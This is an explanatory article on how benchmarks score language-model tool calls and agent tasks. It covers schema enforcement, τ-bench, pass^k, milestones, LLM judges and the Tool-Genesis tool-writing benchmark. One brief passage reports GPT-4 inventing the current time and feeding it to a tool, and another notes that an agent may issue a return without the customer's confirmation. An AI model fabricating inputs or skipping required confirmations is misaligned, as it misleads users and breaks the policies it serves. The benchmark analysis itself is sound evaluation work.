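Without enforcement, all of Llama-3.1-8B's calls on BFCL were schema-valid, but only 68.7% of its orders in OrderBench were. A validity score depends on the schema and prompt as well as the model.

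### When the constraint changes the answer

Enforcing a schema can make answers worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough for a phone or laptop, to make 200 calendar bookings. All the calls were schema-valid whether the prompt merely asked for JSON or the software enforced the schema, but enforcement reduced the share of correct calls from 91.5% to 48.0%.

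In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The constrained model got the date, time, attendee and topic right but set the duration to 180 minutes. The schema required a whole number of at least 1, so 180 was valid. Of the constrained model's 104 wrong calls, 102 had a wrong duration and no other error.

Verma found a similar loss on 200 school mathematics problems, for some models more than others.

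| Test | Model | Correct with JSON requested | Correct with JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar calls (Ray) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| Mathematics (Verma) | Llama-3.1-8B | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Mathematics (Verma) | gpt-oss-20b | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Mathematics (Verma) | Qwen3-8B | 95.1% | 93.9% |

This is consistent with the formula for constrained decoding, in which the constraint leaves the odds between legal tokens unchanged at any single step. But the model predicts each token from the ones before it, so forcing a different token early on can shift all the later probabilities. In particular, the constraint may leave no place for a model to write out the reasoning it would normally produce before answering.

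That explanation suits mathematics better than the calendar task, where the model only had to copy the duration from the request. An error so concentrated in one field looks more like a quirk of this model with this schema. Ray also found exceptions. SmolLM2, another small model, was poor at producing JSON on request, and the constraint raised its accuracy on a set of simple reasoning tasks from about 13% to 18.7%, by the published averages. Its accuracy also depended on which of two programs enforced the schema. Llama-3.1-8B showed no loss on BFCL, despite losing 25 points on mathematics.

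Ray proposes letting the model solve the task freely and put the answer into the schema afterwards. In a small trial with four models, 40.7% of answers were correct with this method, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start. Ray also recommends reporting the share of outputs that are valid but wrong. In the calendar test, that share rose from 8.5% to 52.0% while schema validity stayed at 100%.

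### Right tools, wrong workflow

When a task needs several tools, the output of one call often becomes the input of another, and a well-formed answer can be wrong in more ways than a single call can. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 233 planning tasks in disaster response. The tasks draw on 26 tools, many of them similar, for jobs such as forecasting rainfall or finding damaged buildings. The model writes a complete plan in JSON, and the evaluator compares it with a reference plan without running any tools.

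Each step of a plan names a tool, its inputs and its outputs. It also states which earlier step it depends on and what it takes from that step. Chen and colleagues give every plan four yes-or-no scores:

| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| Tool accuracy | The plan has the right number of steps and the right tool at each |
| Parameter accuracy | Tool accuracy holds, and all inputs and outputs match |
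| Dependency accuracy | Tool accuracy holds, and all dependencies match |
| Exact match | Parameter accuracy and dependency accuracy both hold |

By definition, an exact match implies the other three scores, and parameter accuracy and dependency accuracy each imply tool accuracy. Parameter accuracy and dependency accuracy don't imply each other, because they check different fields. For example, a reference plan might forecast rainfall, convert the data and then predict flood depth. A plan that gets every input and output right but lists the flood prediction as dependent on the first step instead of the second has parameter accuracy but not dependency accuracy. The reverse is true of a plan that gets the dependencies right but feeds the wrong rainfall file into the first step.

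Separate scores for tools, parameters and dependencies do not determine the exact-match rate. Suppose 70% of a model's plans have the right tools, 60% have both the right tools and the right parameters, and 60% have both the right tools and the right dependencies. Then 10% of plans have the right tools but wrong parameters, and 10% have the right tools but wrong dependencies. If these are the same plans, the exact-match rate is 60%. If they don't overlap, it is 50%.

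Chen and colleagues found that every model scored lower on exact match than on tool accuracy, under each of five methods of prompting it to plan. The average gap ranged from 6.7 to 9.0 points across methods. The largest single gap was for Llama-3.3-70B, which chose the right tools in 60.94% of its plans but got only 38.63% exactly right, so 52 of its 142 plans with the right tools had some other error. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best model, reached 82.40% tool accuracy and 73.39% exact match with its best method. As a control, the researchers took the correct tools for every task and filled in the parameters at random, which gave 100% tool accuracy and 0% exact match.

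Some of the gap may come from the strictness of the comparison, since a plan that differs from the reference might still work. Broken JSON explains very little of it, because a format error was the first fault in at most 0.2% of failed plans under any method.

Even so, one model improved greatly when the researchers enforced JSON. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 57.94% of plans exactly right when it answered directly, but only 36.05% when prompted to reason step by step first. Turning on the provider's JSON mode raised the score with reasoning to 62.23%. Chen and colleagues conclude that free-form reasoning had been interfering with the structured plan. Improved readability alone can't explain the gain, because hardly any plans were unreadable before. This is one run with one model, but it is the opposite of Ray's calendar result, so the effect of a format constraint on correctness is hard to predict without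 testing the specific model and task.

### Fewer invalid calls, more pointless ones

In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) sort bad calls in a longer run into three types. Interface misuse is a call that breaks the schema. An execution failure is a schema-valid call that the tool cannot carry out, for instance because a file does not exist. Semantic misuse is a schema-valid call that does not help with the task, such as searching the wrong log.

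Their evidence is thin because they tested only one model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on eight software-maintenance tasks, and it completed none of them. When they replaced prose descriptions of the tools with JSON Schema, the average number of invalid calls per run fell from 5.39 to 3.72 and execution failures fell from 0.54 to zero, but semantic misuse rose from 0.93 to 3.03. If no call was counted in more than one category, the model seems to have made about as many bad calls as before (6.75 per run, down from 6.86), with more of them in the correct format.

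### Valid at the first try or after retries

An application without constrained decoding can reach high validity by rejecting invalid calls and asking the model again. Reports of validity scores therefore need to include the number of attempts allowed. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures: final validity, the share of outputs that pass the validator by the end of the process, and zero-retry success, the share that pass after one request to the model.

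The share of calls that are valid on the first try can be much lower than the share that are valid after retries. Suppose 80% of a model's calls are valid on the first try, and the application allows two retries, each with the same 80% chance of producing a valid call. Only 0.2³ of the calls, or 0.8%, are still invalid at the end, so final validity is 99.2%. A developer who reads "99% valid" would not know that one call in five needed at least one retry, which added cost and delay.

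This calculation assumes that each retry has an independent chance of success, which is often untrue. Shapiro and colleagues connected the same model, GPT-4o mini, to five business tasks in six ways, five of which used different software libraries. In a small test with 25 items for each, three of the six produced valid output every time on the first try, two managed 80%, and one managed 60%. Allowing retries did not improve any of these rates, but it raised the average number of requests to the model from 1.0 to 1.6 for the two at 80% and to 2.2 for the one at 60%. Those averages are consistent with every failing item using four requests and failing each time. The cause was presumably a lasting mismatch between the library and the schema that retrying could not fix.

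Retries also don't help with a call that is valid but wrong, as Ray points out. The retry loop stops at the first output that fits the schema, and an order for two bowls with avocado fits on the first try. In the main run by Shapiro and colleagues, 642 of the 1,194 document-extraction outputs that passed the validator fell short of the researchers' threshold, a near-perfect task score. For report summaries, only 9 of 737 valid outputs did.

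## How is success on the user's whole task decided?

An evaluator has to examine the agent's replies and the environment state after the run to determine whether customers got what they asked for, because a validator can't check this. The environment state is the contents of the databases, files and accounts that the tools read and change. The evaluator can compare the final state with an expected one, run tests on the result, search the replies for required facts, check whether the agent reached milestones during the run, or ask an LLM judge. Many benchmarks combine two or more of these methods.

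### Comparing the database with the expected one

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in simulated customer service conversations. The agent gets a company's policy document and tools that read and write the company's database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees. The retail part has 115 tasks and a database of 1,000 orders, and the airline part has 50 tasks and 2,000 reservations.

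One retail customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The refund on the bottle is $54.04 and the exchange would save $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle.

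The task's authors recorded this return as the only correct change to the database, and listed the two amounts as facts that the agent must give. When the simulated customer ends the conversation, the evaluator calculates a reward:

```
r = r_action × r_output
```

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Otherwise each is 0. An agent that returns the bottle but miscalculates the saving on the exchange therefore scores 0 for the task. The agent can look up orders in any sequence and word its messages as it likes, because neither affects the final database.

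In the booking example, the agent that cancelled the right booking but promised 80 euros would fail under this reward, because "40" would not appear in its messages. But the string search is crude. A promise of 140 euros would pass because "140" contains "40", and a correct promise of "forty euros" would fail.

Comparing databases works only if a task has exactly one acceptable outcome. If a customer's instructions leave out the preferred payment method, for example, the simulated customer may name a different one on each run, and the evaluator will fail agents that did nothing wrong. To find such ambiguities, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined every task it rarely or never solved. They accepted slow annotation in exchange for fast, objective scoring. The method doesn't suit requests with many good answers, such as planning a weekend in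 the mountains.

The policy document matters more in the airline part than in the retail part. When Yao and colleagues withheld it from GPT-4o, retail success fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, but airline success fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. A model can guess most retail rules from common sense, but not a baggage allowance that depends on cabin and membership tier. Even a full reward doesn't prove that the agent obeyed the policy, since it may have issued a return without asking the customer to confirm. Where the policy requires the agent to refuse a request and change nothing, an agent that does nothing passes the database check.

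### Testing conditions in the final state

The simulated customers in τ-bench can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom part in which the customer also has tools, because people whose phones have lost their connection may have to restart them or switch off airplane mode themselves. The agent can enable roaming on the account, for example, but it has to talk the customer through any steps on the phone itself.

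Barres and colleagues built the tasks from small faults, each defined by three kinds of function. For a phone left in airplane mode, an initialisation function turns the mode on, a solution function turns it off, and an assertion function tests whether the phone has service. A program combined these faults into 2,285 tasks, and the researchers kept a balanced sample of 114. They verified automatically that each task's assertions hold after all the solution steps, and that the problem persists until then.

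The evaluator scores a telecom run by executing only the assertion functions. Any route that restores the connection passes, but the evaluator misses changes that no assertion covers. In the booking example, an assertion that B-417 is cancelled would pass an agent that had cancelled both bookings, whereas comparing the databases would fail it. The same trade-off applies when the agent produces a program and the evaluator runs unit tests on it.

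τ²-bench also offers two checks on the conversation itself. One tests a statement in plain language, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem. The other looks for every expected call in the trajectory. Each task specifies which checks count, through a setting called `reward_basis` in Sierra's *τ-Bench*, the documentation from the company behind the series. Two scores from the same benchmark can therefore rest on different kinds of evidence.

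In March 2026 Sierra released *𝜏³-Bench*, which adds banking tasks. The agent must find the relevant rules among 698 internal documents, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. To resolve a disputed transaction, it might have to find the dispute policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in the correct order. The evaluator again checks the database and ignores how convincing the conversation sounds. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time of release, completed about 25% of the tasks. When Sierra gave models exactly the documents they needed, performance rose only to about 40%, so searching was not the only difficulty.

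Sierra also added spoken conversations. Text agents that reason before answering complete about 85% of the tasks, compared with 31–51% for voice agents on clean audio and 26–38% with realistic noise and interruptions. One misheard letter in a confirmation code can block the login and every step after it. The task then fails the check on the final database, however well the agent uses tools.

### Succeeding once or every time

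A single run is weak evidence, because the agent and the simulated customer may both behave differently next time. Yao and colleagues use two measures for repeated trials. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If an evaluator runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed, the estimates are:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
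pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is 0 if b is larger than a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent solves a task in trials A, B and C but fails in trial D. The four trials form six pairs. All six contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. Only AB, AC and BC contain two successes, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5.

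| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 − 0/6 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 − 0/4 = 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 − 0/1 = 1 | 0/1 = 0 |

With one trial, pass@k and pass^k are equal. More trials raise pass@k, which requires only one success, and lower pass^k, which requires every trial to succeed. pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten drafts and keep one that works, while pass^k suits customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and the company needs every attempt to go well.

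Counting pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that two trials both succeed, although four trials of one task still give only a rough figure. Raising the measured success rate to the power k is simpler, and gives 0.75², or 0.56, for two trials. However, this overestimates the chance on average, because random error in the measured rate raises the average of its square.

pass^k also distinguishes agents with the same average. An agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 0.75. An agent that solves every task three times out of four has a pass^8 of 0.75⁸, or 0.10. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61.2% of retail tasks on average, with a pass^8 just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks far more reliably than others.

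### Checking after every turn

BFCL, the leaderboard that scores single calls by comparing syntax trees, also includes multi-turn conversations with simulated systems. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four benchmarks, describes the multi-turn evaluation as matching the simulator's state against an expected state. When an item fails, the audit's software can identify the first failed turn and the field in which the states differ.

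A state check does not work for turns in which the user only asks for information, because the state stays the same whether or not the model makes the correct lookup. BFCL therefore also uses a response check, which tests whether the results of the reference calls appear among the results of the model's calls.

Checking every turn is stricter than checking only at the end. Suppose an agent puts the wrong delivery address on an order in the second turn and corrects it in the third. The final database is the same as if the agent had made no mistake, so the run would pass τ-bench's comparison but fail a check after the second turn.

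Version 4 of BFCL comes closer to testing whole tasks. Gorilla lists web search, memory management and a test of sensitivity to prompt format among its additions. The overall score combines single calls with longer tasks, so the multi-turn column is a better guide than the total for choosing a model for long conversations.

### Milestones and forbidden events

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025), in *TOOLSANDBOX*, score progress during the run as well as the end state. Their benchmark has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools, many of which depend on settings that other tools change. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. The authors defined four milestones:

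1. The settings database shows that mobile service is on.
2. The agent calls `search_contacts` with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls `send_message` with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The messaging database contains a message to the right number with roughly the expected text, after milestone 3.

The evaluator rates how closely each turn of the conversation resembles each milestone, from 0 to 1. It then matches milestones to turns to get the highest average similarity that the required order allows. An agent can try to send the message, get a connection error, switch on the service and try again without losing points. If it finds the contact and switches on the service but then stops, and no turn resembles the other two milestones, it scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.5. The user's message has not been sent, so an average of such scores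 does not measure the share of tasks completed.

Lu and colleagues also define minefields, which are events that must not happen. In one task, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that supplies it. GPT-4 invented a time and passed it to `timestamp_diff`, a tool that calculates the interval between two times. That call was a minefield, so the run scored 0. If M⁺ is the milestone score and M⁻ the similarity to the minefields, the final score is:

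```
score = M⁺ if M⁻ = 0, otherwise 0
```

Writing milestones takes expert work. One annotator created each scenario and another played the agent to validate it. The milestones also rely on some assumptions about how the agent will do the task, so an agent that already knew the phone number would miss the `search_contacts` milestone.

Lu and colleagues criticise τ-bench for requiring a single predetermined sequence of actions. This criticism seems too strong, because τ-bench's reward depends on the final database and the agent's replies, and the agent can do lookups in any order. The criticism is fairer for changes that the agent can't undo, such as an exchange, which τ-bench's shop allows only once per order.

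### Claims and judges

Many requests change nothing in a database, so only the agent's answer can be checked. For example, a user may ask which nearby park opens first and how long the drive takes. MCP-Atlas, which has 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers according to CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* (2026), scores such answers by claim coverage. Each reference answer is a list of factual claims, and coverage is the share of them that an LLM judge finds in the agent's reply. If the reference has four claims and the reply gives the right park, opening time and distance but the wrong driving time, coverage is 3/4.

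Splitting the answer gives the judge several small questions instead of one large one and allows any wording. But coverage alone does not show how the agent obtained the facts, so an agent that remembers or guesses an opening time gets the same credit as one that looked it up.

LiveMCPBench, another benchmark of MCP tools, also uses an LLM judge. A judge that reads the trajectory can check whether the tool calls support the answer. However, its judgments are not exactly repeatable, and Vaghasiya and colleagues found that repeated evaluations of one LiveMCPBench set-up gave widely different scores.

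In their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, a program first checks fixed conditions after each turn, such as whether a file exists or a record has changed, and a single failed condition fails the turn. The judge then rates only what code can't test reliably, such as whether a confirmation is adequate, and can't overrule a failed condition. For the booking request, polite wording couldn't make up for a missing cancellation. If a call fails and the agent corrects it, the software records success after repair separately from success at the first attempt.

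### Scores in 2026

Telecom, the newest part of τ²-bench, no longer distinguishes the strongest models. In June 2025, Barres and colleagues reported scores of 34% for GPT-4.1 and 49% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%.

The other parts are harder, as one model's results show. Aleph Alpha's October 2026 scores for its Kolibri-1 model, reproduced in LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, ranged from 94.7% on telecom to 38.1% on τ³-bench's banking tasks. LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* ranks Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro first of four models on τ³-bench as a whole.

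| Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-5.4 | 98.9% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | Kolibri-1 | 94.7% |
| τ²-bench, airline | Kolibri-1 | 76.7% |
| τ²-bench, retail | Kolibri-1 | 69.9% |
| τ³-bench, overall | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 72.9% |
| τ³-bench, banking | Kolibri-1 | 38.1% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Fable 5 | 83.3% |
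| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% |

The MCP-Atlas scores date from June 2026 or earlier. CodingFleet warns against comparing Google's figure for Gemini with Anthropic's for Claude, because each company used its own software to run the agent. Differences in set-up can change scores by much more than the 0.3 points between those two models. GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, scores 89.7% in Codesota's *Tau2-Bench* but 63.2% on a list by Steel. Steel takes its figure from Sierra's leaderboard and notes that GPT-5.2 simulated the customer. The two scores probably come from different tasks as well as different simulated customers.

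Newer flagship models may not have scores on these tests. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* omit τ-bench, BFCL and MCP-Atlas, but they include other tests of whole tasks. On one of these, AutomationBench, GPT-6 Astra scores 41.4% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 18.1%.

A model's rank can change between call-level and task-level tests. In MCP-Bench, o3 was slightly ahead of GPT-5 on schema compliance but behind it on judged task fulfilment, and Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 90B also swapped order between the two measures. Both reversals were between closely ranked models, and the weakest models scored poorly on both measures.

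Models' ranks also change from one task-level test to another. In the original τ-bench results, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash on retail tasks (21.7% to 17.4%) but lower on airline tasks (14.0% to 26.0%). There were only 50 airline tasks, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Still, a company choosing an agent for airline bookings would learn more from the airline score than from an average of the two.

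### Should only the outcome count?

Customers don't care which lookup came first, and there are often several good ways to reach the same result. Lu and colleagues point out that an agent may use different tools, use the same tools in a different order, or reach the result by trial and error. An evaluator that requires one route will fail some agents that completed the task, including those that recovered sensibly from an error. Outcome scoring avoids this and allows a fair comparison between agents with quite different designs.

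A single pass-or-fail score doesn't show a developer what to repair when an agent fails. Vaghasiya and colleagues therefore argue for separate scores for tool invocation, task completion and verification of the outcome. A smaller step is to report the two halves of τ-bench's reward separately. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) does this for the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, with one rate for correct databases and another for correct communication. As with the plans in DisasterBench, the overall success rate can't be calculated from these two rates, but they show whether to work first on the agent's actions or on what it tells the customer.

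The agent's sequence of calls can also help with diagnosis without affecting whether the agent passes. Sierra's software lets developers check whether the agent made the expected calls, even on tasks where `reward_basis` leaves those calls out of the reward. On these tasks, an agent that reaches the right database state through unexpected calls still passes, and when a run fails, developers can look for the first call that differs from the expected ones.

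## How are tools that a model writes scored at four levels?

The whole-task benchmarks described so far give the agent tools that already work. Task success is a weak test of tools that a model writes, because completing a task may require only a small part of what the tool should do. Early work on tool writing, such as CREATOR and *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (both 2023), mostly measured whether the new tools helped a model answer questions. Tool-Genesis, the benchmark that introduced the four levels, also scores the tools themselves.

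### From a requirement to a server

Xia and colleagues give a model a requirement in plain language and ask it to write an MCP server, including the tools' schemas and the code behind them. For comparison, they collected 86 existing servers with 508 tools, and assembled 2,150 tasks and 9,441 unit tests. On average, there are about six tools and 25 tasks per server, and nearly 19 tests per tool.

One example server in the paper searches Airbnb with two tools, `airbnb_search` and `airbnb_listing_details`. The search tool accepts 12 arguments but requires only `location`. A model asked to write tools that help travellers find holiday lets could infer that a search needs a place, dates and a number of guests. The request would give it little reason to add `cursor`, which pages through results, or `ignoreRobotsText`, which overrides a website's rules for automated visitors.

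The researchers launched every candidate server in a sandbox, merged near-duplicates, and removed servers that needed outside credentials or risky permissions. This makes the results reproducible but leaves the benchmark with few tools like `cancel_booking`, which would need access to a company's accounts.

Each model works in two settings. In a single pass, it writes the server without running any code. As an agent, it can run its code, read the errors and fix them.

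### Launching the server and comparing its interface

Surface compliance has two measures. A server's compliance score is 1 if it returns a list of tools that can be parsed and fits OpenAI's format for tool schemas, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark reports the average of these scores across servers. For the execution score, the evaluator launches each server three times and calculates the share of launches after which it responds within a time limit.

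The next level, schema fidelity, compares the written tools with those of the reference server. The measure is called Schema-F1, and the evaluator calculates it in four steps:

1. It writes each tool's name and argument definitions as a single string.
2. It converts each string into a vector, which is a list of numbers, using a small embedding model. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
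3. It pairs written tools with reference tools so that the total similarity is as high as possible, using each tool at most once. This is called maximum-weight bipartite matching, and the similarity of two tools is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
4. It counts the pairs whose similarity reaches a fixed threshold.

If m pairs reach the threshold, the formulas are:

```
precision = m / (number of written tools)
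recall    = m / (number of reference tools)
Schema-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose a reference server for bookings has four tools and the model writes three. These invented similarities show how the matching works:

| Written tool | `list_bookings` | `cancel_booking` | `change_booking` | `refund_policy` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find_bookings` | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
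| `cancel_reservation` | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| `send_receipt` | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The best pairing matches `find_bookings` with `list_bookings`, `cancel_reservation` with `cancel_booking`, and `send_receipt` with `refund_policy`, for a total of 2.31. With a threshold of 0.8, only two of these pairs count. Precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and Schema-F1 is 4/7, or 0.57.

A good interface can get a low score. The model might have put the refund rules into the result of `cancel_reservation`, so that customers don't need a separate tool for them. Schema-F1 would still penalise the missing tool, because it measures similarity to one particular design. It probably also misses some small but serious differences. Making an optional argument required changes little of a long schema's text, so the vector should hardly change, but every call that omits the argument would then fail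 validation.

### The right field names with the wrong refund

To measure functional correctness, the evaluator runs unit tests on the written server, including some with invalid input that should produce a particular error.

The evaluator gives each output a score between 0 and 1, in two equal parts. One part compares key paths, which are the names that lead to each value in a JSON document. In `{"booking": {"refund": 40}}`, for example, the path to the number is `booking.refund`. The evaluator calculates precision and recall over the two sets of paths and combines them in the same way as for Schema-F1. The other part is the similarity between embeddings of the two outputs, with negative values set to zero:

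```
test score = ½ × key-path score + ½ × embedding similarity
```

The key-path score ignores the values completely. Suppose the expected output is `{"status": "cancelled", "refund_eur": 40}`. The formula treats some possible outputs as follows:

| Output of the written tool | Key-path score | Possible test score |
|---|---|---|
| `{"status": "cancelled", "refund_eur": 40}` | 1 | 1 |
| `{"status": "cancelled", "refund_eur": 80}` | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
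| `{"status": "cancelled", "refund": 40}` | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| `{"result": "cancelled", "refund": 40}` | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |

A tool that doubles every refund gets full credit for its key paths. Its total would probably be close to 1, because its output differs from the reference output by a single digit and their embeddings should be very similar. A tool that returns the correct refund under different field names can't score more than 0.5, although a customer would much prefer it. The model also can't reliably match the reference's field names, because it gets only a plain-language requirement.

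The tests also use the reference tools' names. Under the definition as printed, a working `cancel_reservation` would fail every test of `cancel_booking` unless the evaluator maps one name to the other.

The results table has two columns for unit tests, labelled soft and hard, which the paper defines differently in two appendices. In one, soft is the average of the score above over standard tests, and hard is the average over a set that also includes boundary cases. In the other, soft and hard are pass rates under lenient and strict matching. The hard column could therefore reflect harder tests or stricter matching, and its values are difficult to interpret as the share of tests that a tool passes.

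### A success formula that does not fit the results

For task success, a fixed agent based on Qwen3-14B attempts the tasks twice, once with the written server and once with the reference server. An LLM judge scores each run from 0 to 1. Qwen3-14B will fail some tasks even with perfect tools, and comparing the scores helps avoid counting those failures against the model that wrote the tools. Replacing a doubtful part with a known good one also helps to trace other kinds of failure.

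Xia and colleagues combine the judge's two scores into one. If s_ref is the score with the reference tools and s_gen the score with the written (generated) tools, the printed formula is:

```
task success = (1 − s_ref) / (1 − s_gen + ε)
```

The symbol ε stands for a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula gives strange results for ordinary inputs:

| s_ref | s_gen | Result (ignoring ε where possible) |
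|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The result is 0 whenever the reference tools score perfectly, even if the written tools do too. When both sets of tools fail completely, the result is 1. If only the written tools score perfectly, the formula divides by ε alone and gives an enormous number, so a single such task could dominate the average.

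The published results show that the researchers can't have applied this formula throughout. In a single pass, no server written by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 launched, and the model's task success is 0.000. Since s_gen can't be negative, the formula gives every task at least 1 − s_ref, so an average of zero would require the reference tools to be perfect on every task. Every other model would then also score zero, but GPT-5.1 scores 0.372. Either the evaluator gave a zero to servers that didn't launch under a separate rule, or it used another formula.

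A plain ratio, s_gen / s_ref, would match the stated purpose, but this is a guess. The benchmark's project page ranks models by task success and does not define the score. The solver, tasks and reference tools were the same for every model, so the column is probably still a reasonable guide to which models wrote more useful tools, though its absolute values are less trustworthy.

### What the models scored

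Xia and colleagues tested 14 models. Four of them illustrate the main patterns:

| Model and setting | Compliance | Execution | Schema-F1 | Tests (soft) | Tests (hard) | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, single pass | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.688 | 0.281 | 0.161 | 0.372 |
| GPT-5.1, agent | 0.895 | 0.941 | 0.867 | 0.421 | 0.246 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4.1, single pass | 0.860 | 0.738 | 0.675 | 0.261 | 0.129 | 0.330 |
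| GPT-4.1, agent | 0.884 | 0.756 | 0.691 | 0.288 | 0.145 | 0.433 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, single pass | 0.872 | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.084 | 0.037 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, agent | 0.849 | 0.977 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.255 | 0.581 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, single pass | 0.744 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, agent | 0.733 | 0.964 | 0.821 | 0.342 | 0.180 | 0.472 |

None of these models is newer than December 2025, so the scores don't show what current AI can do. The relationships between the columns are more interesting.

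Claude Haiku 3.5 scores about 0.74 on compliance whether or not it can run its code, but its execution score rises from 0.012 to 0.964 when it can. In a single pass, it usually wrote well-formed schemas for a server that would not start. A crash at launch normally comes with an error message, so a model can repair it after seeing the output. An error such as a wrong refund produces no message, and the hard test score rises only to 0.180.

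GPT-5.1 has the highest task success of any model in the agent setting, at 0.604. Nearly all of its launches succeed and its interfaces closely resemble the references, but its hard test score is only 0.246. Gemini 3 Flash scores slightly higher on both interfaces and tests but slightly lower on task success.

Running the code helped GPT-4.1 much less. Its execution, interface and test scores hardly changed, because most of its servers had already started in a single pass. Its task success still rose from 0.330 to 0.433, which the small changes in the other scores do not explain.

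### What compliance and Schema-F1 really measured

The compliance check is defined as requiring a server that responds to a request for its tools, but the single-pass results for Claude Haiku 3.5 are incompatible with that definition. An execution score of 0.012 over 86 servers means about three successful launches out of 258. Even if those launches came from three different servers, at most 3.5% of servers could have returned a list of tools, yet the compliance score is 74.4%. The evaluator presumably checked the schemas as the model had written them, whether or not the server ran. If so, the compliance score measures only the format of the written schemas and doesn't show whether the software works.

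Schema-F1 has the opposite problem, because it depends heavily on the launch. Xia and colleagues describe it as independent of code execution, yet its values follow the execution scores closely. If servers that fail to start score zero, dividing Schema-F1 by the execution score gives a rough estimate of the average interface score among servers that do start:

| Model | Schema-F1, single pass → agent | Schema-F1 ÷ execution, single pass → agent |
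|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.688 → 0.867 | 0.91 → 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.675 → 0.691 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.116 → 0.912 | 0.83 → 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.365 → 0.702 | 0.91 → 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.293 → 0.640 | 0.92 → 0.71 |

DeepSeek-V3.2's interface score nearly doubled in the agent setting, where it could run its code, mainly because more of its servers started. The quotient rose only from 0.91 to 0.94, so the interfaces it designed were about equally good in both settings. The same is true of most models. In a single pass, the quotient is between 0.83 and 1.00 for every model with any running servers, while Schema-F1 ranges from 0.011 to 0.688.

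GPT-4.1 mini is an exception. Its execution score rose from 0.318 to 0.906, but the quotient fell from 0.92 to 0.71. The model may have simplified some interfaces to get the servers running, or the servers that started at the first attempt may have been the easy ones. The averages don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that the published Schema-F1 would mislead a developer who wanted to know whether a model designs good interfaces. To measure that, the evaluator should compare the schemas of all servers, including those that crash.

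### Why task success exceeds the test scores

In both settings, every model has a higher task success score than hard test score, except the model whose servers never launched. GPT-5.1 as an agent scores 0.604 on task success and 0.246 on the hard tests. The levels are therefore not nested, because an agent can complete a task with a tool that fails some of its tests.

Several features of the benchmark make this likely. The instructions for generating tasks specify realistic questions that need one specific tool, while the unit tests also cover missing fields, invalid values and rarely used branches. A search tool that crashes when a user enters a negative price will fail a unit test, but most travellers will never notice the fault. Exact field names also matter less in tasks than in unit tests. A language model will interpret `"refund": 40` correctly even if the unit test expected `refund_eur`.

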